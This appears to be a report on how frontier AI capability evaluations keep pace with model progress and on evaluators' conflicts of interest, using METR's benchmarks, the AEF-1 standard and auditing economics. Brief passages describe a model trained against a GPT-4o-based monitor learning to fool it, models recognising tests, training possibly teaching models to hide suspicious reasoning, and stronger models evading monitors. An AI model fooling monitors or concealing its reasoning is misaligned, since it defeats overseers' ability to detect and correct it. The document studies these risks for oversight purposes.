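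Calendar time eventually becomes a harder limit than money. A person working 40 hours a week puts in about 690 hours in four months, so timing one person on a 690-hour task takes a full doubling period. Hiring more people doesn't shorten the attempt much, because METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. At the same rate of growth, time horizons would rise from 16 hours to 690 in about 22 months.

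The formula assumes a constant doubling time. METR's January estimates were 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With these figures, the illustrative test would last between 9 and 19 months. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that lengthened all the human times by the same factor would cancel out of the formula, since it would raise the ceiling and the horizon together. Errors from poor elicitation would not cancel out. If the model's real horizon is 4 hours instead of the measured 2, the test will wear out four months sooner than the formula predicts.

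The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. A test with a ceiling in that range would wear out much sooner than the formula predicts.

METR's own suite allows a rough check of the formula. With a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 89 days and a ceiling of 16 hours, it gives 141 days. METR put Opus 4.5 on its chart on December 19, 2025, so the suite should have run out on May 9, 2026, one day after METR posted its warning. The close match is luck, since a four-month doubling time would have given late June, and METR named the 16-hour limit only in May. Still, anyone who did the calculation in January with roughly the right ceiling would have found that the enlarged suite had three to five months left, less time than its replacement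 took to appear.

### Seven ways to extend the range

Longer tasks keep the tests tied to human work, but someone has to maintain them as well as build them. When METR revised its suite in January, within ten months of publishing it, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, two-fifths of the total. Most had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. That is a small sum for the industry, but METR had only about 30 people when The Indian Express profiled it in *How do you measure an AI boom?* In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create similar software tasks hard enough to last through 2026, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the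 end of the year.

Evaluators can avoid most of the hours people spend attempting tasks by asking experts to estimate how long each task would take. METR already relies on such estimates. Its count of long tasks rose from 14 to 31, while the number with measured human times fell from six to five. Expert estimates are less accurate than timings, and the tasks that depend on them determine the strongest models' scores. Without timings, evaluators may also miss defects that a person attempting the task would run into. The existing timings may be biased too. ErnestScribbler points out that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the estimated doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

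AI could in principle build and grade tests fast enough to keep up with AI progress. It already flags possible cheating for METR's reviewers, but the models in METR's November update did badly at designing evaluations and scoring arguments. So far, AI helps most with the parts of test-building that are easy to check. Models can also learn to fool AI graders. In one METR experiment, a small model trained directly against a monitor based on the far larger GPT-4o learned to fool it. A developer that trained its models against an AI grader could unintentionally teach them to do the same, and their scores would then rise faster than their ability.

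Combined indices get more use out of existing tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old one saturates. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 a year later, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). An index like this costs little and shows trends well, but it still needs at least one benchmark that the best models cannot fully solve. The 17-point difference also doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous act, because a model could gain those points through mathematics while its hacking ability stayed the same, or the reverse.

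Keeping tasks private and replacing them regularly protects against leaked answers, but it creates practical difficulties, such as finding a provider that will run an open model without retaining any data. Models can still outgrow private tasks, and replacing the tasks changes the measurement. METR's January revision lowered its estimate of the time horizon for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Rerunning old models on new tasks would separate progress from the effect of changing the test, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some were no longer available.

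Trials with human participants measure what AI adds to real work, so they have no fixed ceiling. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. A larger follow-up suggested that newer models sped developers up, but METR concluded that the design no longer worked. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it. Those missing tasks made the measured benefit too small. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any single task hard to interpret. METR has since analysed 5,305 records of its own staff's work with Claude Code to try to put an upper bound on the time saved. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

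Forecasting requires estimating abilities beyond those the tests can measure. METR compared several curves and found that exponential growth fitted the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so early data are almost no help in predicting where that would happen. METR's researchers have also tried role-play, spending two hours in March 2026 acting as if they had AI systems with time horizons of about 200 hours, to see how their work would change.

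A forecast can fail because the trend breaks, or because it was never a trend in the ability people care about. Naam considers the benchmark forecasts far too high for real work, and says that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than predicted between June and October. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support him. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

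If we treat these bands as tasks of three and six hours and fit the same kind of curve as METR uses, the 50% horizon grew from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. That is one doubling every five months, close to METR's trend but from a much lower starting point. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 17 minutes. Four figures are too few to settle this, especially as both 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks OpenAI reported on, but they suggest that both sides could be right. Agents may be improving quickly at work they complete half the time and slowly at work they can do reliably, so a forecast of one would be a poor forecast of the other.

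### From low scores to evidence inside the company

While models were weak, evaluators could argue from low scores that they were safe. METR did so in November 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered the model a low-risk, incremental improvement in automating AI research and replicating on its own, partly because the model's 50% horizon lay between 75 and 350 minutes, which is less than a day's work even at the top of the interval. A rough measurement is enough for this argument as long as the whole interval stays well below the dangerous level.

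A saturated test cannot show that a model is incapable of serious harm, because it gives no reliable upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's tests no longer provided that limit by June 2026, when it relied on the long-term trend and OpenAI's own benchmark scores to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such a limit, an evaluator must show instead that safeguards would prevent the model from causing serious harm, or that the model would not attempt it.

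METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three questions. For alignment, evaluators would examine incidents inside the company and ask whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour. For control, they would ask whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Third, they would ask how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research, which indicates how soon the first two answers will go out of date. METR had already begun to assess each developer as a whole, since several models, released and unreleased, may share the same safeguards.

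Little of this evidence is available to outsiders. A capability test requires the model and some computing power, so an evaluator can test a public model without the developer's help. To judge a company's monitoring, an evaluator would need to know which agent actions the monitor covers, how often it misses planted misbehaviour and whether staff follow up its alerts. Judging whether good conduct is genuine would also require the training history, because a developer that penalised suspicious reasoning during training may have taught the model to conceal it. Tests of conduct can supply only some of the missing evidence, because models often recognise them. METR wrote in its winter progress report that it was unclear whether anyone could build simulations realistic enough to prevent this.

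Answering questions about capability now also requires information from inside the companies. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's main evidence that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed included the company's test scores for every model it had built, three of them stronger than any the public had seen. OpenAI's figures on its research agents come from its own records. They are more informative than a single benchmark (agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of those in writing code to run models), but OpenAI defined the tasks and estimated the success rates. Evaluators therefore need more from developers than they used to, but their access is still at the companies' discretion, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

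Internal evidence also has to keep up with the models. METR found that models with longer time horizons make better monitors but are also better at evading them. A study showing that last year's monitor caught last year's agents therefore needs repeating for each new generation. The developer can at least use its newest model as the monitor, so that the monitor improves along with the agents. This works only if the monitoring model is trustworthy.

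### Whether evaluators can win the race

The optimistic case rests on how regular the growth has been. If evaluators can predict roughly when a suite will run out, they can start on its successor early. On this view, METR's half-year gap was a failure of planning and staffing that more money could have shortened. The money needed is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent on data centres and chips. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement, apparently from METR's own staff, that independent evaluators feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. Funders can help with that lack of capacity.

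Evaluators also need only determine whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, such as being able to carry out a month-long hacking campaign alone. Once they have good tasks around that level, longer ones help little in deciding whether the model has reached it. AI can do some of the work, as it did in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data.

Pessimists accept that growth is regular but point to the human time needed to keep up with it. Making a test last four months longer doubles the human hours required, and for tasks of several hundred hours, timing people alone takes as long as AI ability takes to double. The most important thresholds, including the automation of AI research, probably lie at or beyond that length. If AI also accelerates its own development, ability will double faster and every test will wear out proportionally sooner. At twice the speed, the illustrative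 12-month test would last six months, while people would still take just as long to complete a 16-hour task.

More money would probably close the gap for software tasks that a machine can mark, at least for the next few doublings. The case that it would is much weaker where success depends on judgement, because evaluators can neither score that work automatically nor leave the design of new tests to AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks in November, told MIT Technology Review that the field needs much more work of this kind, according to Newsroom America. METR's test-design task tracks how well AI can design tests by measuring how many AI-designed evaluations METR's own researchers would use.

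## How conflicts of interest reach a result, and the rules against them

Much of an evaluation now depends on judgement, for example about how to count runs in which a model cheated or whether a company's monitoring is good enough. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could influence that judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator with such a stake can publish a misleading result in which every sentence is true, so a rule against false statements isn't enough. Other fields therefore regulate the stakes themselves, and evaluators of AI have begun to write similar rules.

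### How a true report can mislead

An evaluator starts by choosing a question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could accelerate AI research, but not whether its behaviour follows its intended goals. METR stated this limit openly. But an evaluator who wanted to please a developer could choose only questions on which the model was likely to do well, and many readers would take the answers as an assessment of the whole model.

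The choice of method leaves just as much room for a conflict of interest to affect the result. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. METR published all the resulting figures, but another evaluator could choose its counting rule after seeing the results and publish only the figure it preferred, without misreporting anything.

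Effort matters most when testers are looking for something rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n attempts is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 36% chance of finding nothing. With 150 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. A tester who finds nothing can truthfully report "We found no such behaviour" after either number of attempts. Testers also choose when to stop. Those who hope for a clean result may stop as soon as they get one, while those who expect trouble keep looking.

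Whoever then writes up the findings can describe the same data as "we found no evidence of sabotage" or "we could not rule out sabotage." Developers often see the text before publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version. In METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

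Finally, a result may never be published. An evaluator can drop a study with awkward findings, or a developer can order several tests and publish only the best result. Readers can't correct for the missing results because they don't know about them.

Different stakes are likely to affect different choices in an evaluation. Tech Policy Press lists reliance on one client, equity, bonuses and later jobs as sources of bias, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

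| Stake | Choices it is most likely to affect | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Question, effort | The payer can set the scope and the number of days |
| Shares in the developer or a rival | Wording, publication | The share price may react to the public verdict |
| Other business with the developer | Wording, publication | A harsh report could cost the evaluator unrelated sales |
| Future access | Question, wording | The evaluator avoids subjects that might end the invitations |
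| Job prospects | Effort, wording | A member of staff gains by impressing the company under evaluation |
| Donors | Question | Donors decide which organisations and projects can exist |
| Friendships and past jobs | Method, effort | Trust in former colleagues makes an innocent explanation seem sufficient |

Some of these stakes can also make a result too harsh. Someone who left a company on bad terms may look too hard for faults there, a rival's shareholder may gain from a bad report, and a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming findings.

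### Two cases of documented influence

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, and some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know. Epoch disclosed the funding on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have pressed harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set that OpenAI could not see, to check the results.

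The contract therefore changed what the public and the contributors knew about the benchmark and when they knew it. Nobody has shown that it changed a score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI had tested a different version and may have used more computing power.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examines selective publication on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose the better of two anonymous answers. A few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions there and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value.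 That score would be a real measurement, but a reader who didn't know about the other 26 would take it for a typical one.

The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, saying that their policy on private testing was public and that a developer who submitted fewer models had not been treated unfairly. The study had a conflict of interest too, because several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. That is a reason to check its data carefully, but its point about picking the best of 27 scores is arithmetic and holds regardless of who makes it.

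### Three cases in which only a stake is known

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Even if Accenture did the evaluation for free, the joint business would still give it a reason not to offend Anthropic. This conflict of interest does not show that Accenture has softened a report.

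In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds its shares, Anthropic part-owns a company with inside access to its main competitor. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman drew attention to this connection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He quotes no reply from any of the three companies. Goodfire could be too harsh on OpenAI because of its tie to Anthropic, or too lenient in order to keep OpenAI's business.

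In the third case, an evaluator who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman. He links to the disclosures in METR's report, so METR does not appear to have hidden the talks. He objects that METR could still answer "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His post did not mention the job talks.

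The stake was larger than usual because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. But METR's conclusions were unfavorable to the company. METR said that the risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. The job talks are therefore unlikely to have turned a bad result into a good one. They could still have led to a softened sentence or a line of questioning dropped early, and an outsider would be unable to tell.

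METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These reviews are good evidence that depending on a company for access doesn't always silence an evaluator, though nobody knows whether METR would have been harsher if it hadn't depended on Anthropic for access.

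Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical studies, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding, and found that the sponsored ones reached favourable conclusions more often. Such a comparison needs many studies of similar questions by people with and without a stake in the result. Outside evaluators of AI have published few reports, and two evaluators rarely examine the same model for the same danger. Until there are more reports, the rules for AI evaluators have to address conflicts of interest whose average effect nobody has measured.

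### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published the AEF-1 standard on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the standard comes from organisations that will have to meet it.

The condition on control, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose AI system is being evaluated, so an evaluator that OpenAI controlled could not meet this condition when testing an OpenAI model. The condition prohibits control, which is much narrower than influence. A company that pays a modest fee, or decides each year whether to invite the evaluator back, may have a lot of influence over the evaluator without controlling it.

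The condition on conflicts of interest requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist includes questions that help to apply this condition. One covers equity, and would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds in it. Another covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

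An evaluator with a serious conflict can therefore meet this condition by telling readers about it. Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't exclude anyone, which matters in a field where most people with the right skills have had some contact with the companies. But it doesn't remove the temptation to bias the result, and readers who learn that a stake exists still have to guess how much it changed.

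AEF-1's guidance on how long an evaluation needs is also relevant to bias, because a developer that allows only a few days limits how much evaluators can search, even if it never asks them to ignore a problem. Disclosing the time allowed at least lets readers see when a failure to find problems came from a short search.

Forum members have added rules of their own. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows principles that "expand upon" AEF-1. Under METR's policy on conflicts, staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would "have materially less trust in the assessment". This test is broader than a question about current employment, since job talks or a close friendship would clearly be relevant too. Its weakness is that METR decides what the reasonable outsider would think.

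### The open letter of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, the Forum published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, after several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed it when it was published, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce later reported more than 200 signatories. They signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not bind their employers.

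The letter's independence clause goes further than AEF-1's rule on control. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and to mitigate their conflicts as well as disclose them. They also set three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with those companies.
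- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic breaks the second condition unless it is too small to be "significant", a word the letter does not define. Goodfire's case is less clear. The first condition covers ownership by any frontier company, including rivals of the one under evaluation. But a minority investor owns part of a company without necessarily governing it, and the signatories did not say how large a shareholding they would accept.

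The third condition allows ordinary fees, provided the evaluator is paid the same amount whatever it finds. Promising the evaluator a job in return for a good report would break the condition, since a job is a reward. The more realistic danger is that an evaluator hopes a good impression will lead to a job offer, which would not clearly break the condition.

Other demands in the letter would limit the ways a conflict of interest can affect a result. The signatories want companies to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. A second evaluator with different ties may ask a question that the first avoided, or treat the same data differently. The signatories also want evaluators to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work. They ask for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering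 report, so that evaluators have less reason to fear losing future work.

These demands have no legal force. The AI Evaluator Forum letter describes its list as incomplete and calls for such conditions to be standardised and enforced. NPR reported later that month that evaluators face a lopsided relationship with the companies and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform set of rules.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

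The most detailed criticism of these rules came two months later. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued on November 28, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that the Forum's members were too closely tied to the AI industry to call themselves independent. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published a second essay on December 3, calling the standard "Swiss cheese" and complaining that its 19 pages ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references were about AI, and about a third were self-citations.

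His simplest objection is that the employment question has no look-back period. It covers people who work for a developer during the evaluation but not those who left the month before, recently finished a consulting contract or are considering a job offer. The wording he quotes supports him. Scientific journals usually ask about the past as well. *PNAS*, a general science journal, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission, and he cites the medical journal *JAMA* as another example.

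Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the job talks. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not list his recent job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion risks and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that either man changed a finding. Both connections were public, but a look-back question would have put them where readers of the evaluation could see them.

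A 48-month rule would affect many people. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, so it would have covered her until the summer of 2026, a period that includes nearly all of METR's published work on OpenAI's models. Requiring disclosure would have added one sentence to each METR report, but a ban would have excluded the founder of the best-known evaluator from most of the work it was founded to do. Adding a look-back period to AEF-1 is therefore easy to justify, but disqualifying everyone it covers would be much harder to justify.

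Bak-Coleman is right about AEF-1's text on competitors, but the gap is narrower than his heading might suggest. The control condition covers only the system provider, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI's models without breaking it, although the evaluator would have to disclose Anthropic's shares. The Forum's own open letter would prohibit a rival from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, so the Forum could close this gap by making AEF-1 consistent with the letter.

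For smaller conflicts of interest, evaluation teams could adapt a rule from medicine. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines, consider a tie to a company relevant if the company's product competes with one the guideline discusses. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a specialist in job talks with an AI developer could explain the data to colleagues, who would then write the conclusions without that person. This would keep scarce expertise available, but the team would need enough other people to judge the evidence.

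Bak-Coleman's objection about relatives depends more on interpretation. He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister and whose father has invested in the same company. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. But AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would cover such an obvious case, so an evaluator who kept quiet would break the standard. Still, people often fail to see their own family ties and friendships as conflicts, and specific questions help honest people notice what they would otherwise leave out. These questions could reasonably cover siblings, parents and business partners, but friendship is much harder to define, especially in a field where so many people have worked together.

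The conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is only about a page long, as Bak-Coleman points out, but a journal also has an editor who can question an author's disclosure or refuse the paper. An evaluator that publishes on its own website fills in the AEF-1 checklist itself, with no such editor to review it. Better questions on the checklist would help, but someone outside the organisation would still have to check the answers.

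He argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over current evaluations. The condition on control does not cover this, because a company that decides whom to invite next year controls its own premises, not the evaluator. Disclosure adds little, since almost every outside evaluator of unreleased models depends on future access in the same way. The open letter's demand for protection against retaliation comes closer to addressing the problem, but a company can decline to renew an arrangement without giving a reason, which would make retaliation very difficult to prove. Any voluntary standard has this limit, and better drafting of AEF-1 would not remove it.

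The broadest objection concerns donors. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI, worked at a university centre funded by effective altruists and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the same movement. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that assess those companies.

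He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his argument is about the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend. This is a fair point about public trust but weaker evidence of bias. His chart, which he describes as incomplete, shows who knows and funds whom, but it doesn't show that these ties changed the result of any evaluation. A donor's own interests may also conflict, since someone who owns shares in an AI company and fears what AI could do has reasons to want both good and bad news.

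AEF-1's condition on control does not cover donors with stakes in AI companies, because a donor is not the system provider. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard also allows donors to keep those stakes undisclosed. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might cover a donor who provided half of an evaluator's budget and owned a large share of the company being evaluated, but the evaluator would first need to know what the donor owned. METR's reasonable outsider would need the same information. An evaluator could provide it by asking its largest donors about their holdings in AI companies and publishing the answers with each report.

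## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Disclosing a financial tie does not remove it. Even if an evaluator's fee does not depend on its findings, as the Forum's open letter demands, the evaluator can still lose money by criticising a client, because the client decides whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026): "Is my business going to dry up?"

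### What one unfavourable report costs

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year. It renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after an unfavourable one. The evaluator values a dollar it will receive next year at 90 cents today, so its discount factor is 0.9. If all its reports are favourable, the contract is worth

V = F / (1 − dp) = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ $5.3 million

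Here F is the yearly fee, d is the discount factor and p is the chance of renewal after a favourable report. The formula adds this year's fee to every later fee, each reduced for the delay and for the chance that the contract has ended by then.

One unfavourable report lowers the chance of renewal from p to q, in this case from 90% to 50%. The expected loss is

d × (p − q) × V = 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.26 ≈ $1.9 million

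That is nearly two years' fees, although the fee for the report itself is the same either way. With a much smaller gap, where the developer renewed 80% of the time after an unfavourable report, the evaluator would still expect to lose about $470,000. When the two chances of renewal are equal, p − q is zero and so is the expected loss, whether the developer nearly always renews or never does.

The $1.9 million is lost revenue. The lost profit is smaller, because the evaluator no longer has to spend money on doing the work. The loss is also smaller if the evaluator quickly finds another client, but few companies train frontier models. The loss grows if other developers read the report and hire a more lenient evaluator.

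Results can become biased even if no evaluator responds to this incentive. Suppose one evaluator always reports favourably and another always reports unfavourably. After five renewal decisions, the lenient evaluator has a 59% chance of still having the contract and the strict one has a 3% chance. The developer would end up with a lenient evaluator, which may sincerely believe its own reports.

Even with spot checks, a false favourable report can be more profitable than an honest one. Suppose an inspector checks one report in five, always recognises a false favourable report, and bars its writer from further work. After a favourable report, the remaining years of the contract are worth about $4.3 million, so a one-in-five chance of losing them has an expected cost of about $850,000. The evaluator would still expect to make about $1 million more by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly.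 To make honest reporting more profitable, the inspector would have to check about 45% of reports or impose a much heavier penalty.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed these incentives and measured the results. From 1996, the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. The state pollution regulator certified auditors and could bar them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

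Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random half kept the old arrangement. For the other half, the researchers made four changes over the audit years 2009 and 2010:

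- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

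Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the backcheck readings were over it. Most of the reported readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious.

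| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the change.

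The researchers also surveyed the plants about six months after the last audit visits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with nearly all of the improvement in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this result, and the fall shrank by between a third and a half when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many remained over the limit. Those plants were at most risk from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

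Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures tentative. They tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though they had not randomised its timing. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the backchecks might eventually start colluding with auditors.

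### Applying the reform to a handful of developers

The Gujarat experiment involved hundreds of plants and 34 or 42 audit firms, depending on the year. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more evaluators able to test their models. Central payment works just as well in such a small market, because an evaluator paid from a fund doesn't depend on income from the company it is evaluating.

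Random assignment is harder to copy because METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research specialise in different dangers, so a lottery among them would often send the wrong team. A new team also has to learn a developer's internal systems before it can judge them. Financial auditors similarly need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning them for longer than a year. The essential point is that the developer doesn't choose its evaluator. A public agency or an independent panel could match evaluators to developers by expertise for a fixed term, then decide on the next term regardless of whether the developer liked the report.

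Backchecks suit some AI evaluations better than others. A second team could rerun a sample of capability tests on the same checkpoint and compare scores, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a company's monitoring is good enough, because that is a matter of judgement. Paying evaluators to match the second team would then be a mistake, because it would penalise a team for finding a vulnerability that the other had missed. A bonus could safely reward results that others can reproduce, but not agreement in general.

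One advantage of a small market is that everyone knows the few evaluators, so each has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation encourages better audits even when companies hire their own auditors, but they add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. More truthful reports about AI developers would not have the same effect if nobody had the power to act on them.

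### What credit ratings and financial audits add

Duflo and colleagues had in mind the American experience with credit rating agencies and accounting firms. Rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, and the borrower often pays for the grade. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied ratings of bundled loans at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but both found the pattern that the renewal calculation predicts.

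Most reforms dealt with only part of the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay for ratings upfront. This protected an agency's fee for the current rating but not its income from future ones, which accounts for the whole $1.9 million in the example above. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a body that decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. It also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, the kind of side business that Accenture has with Anthropic.

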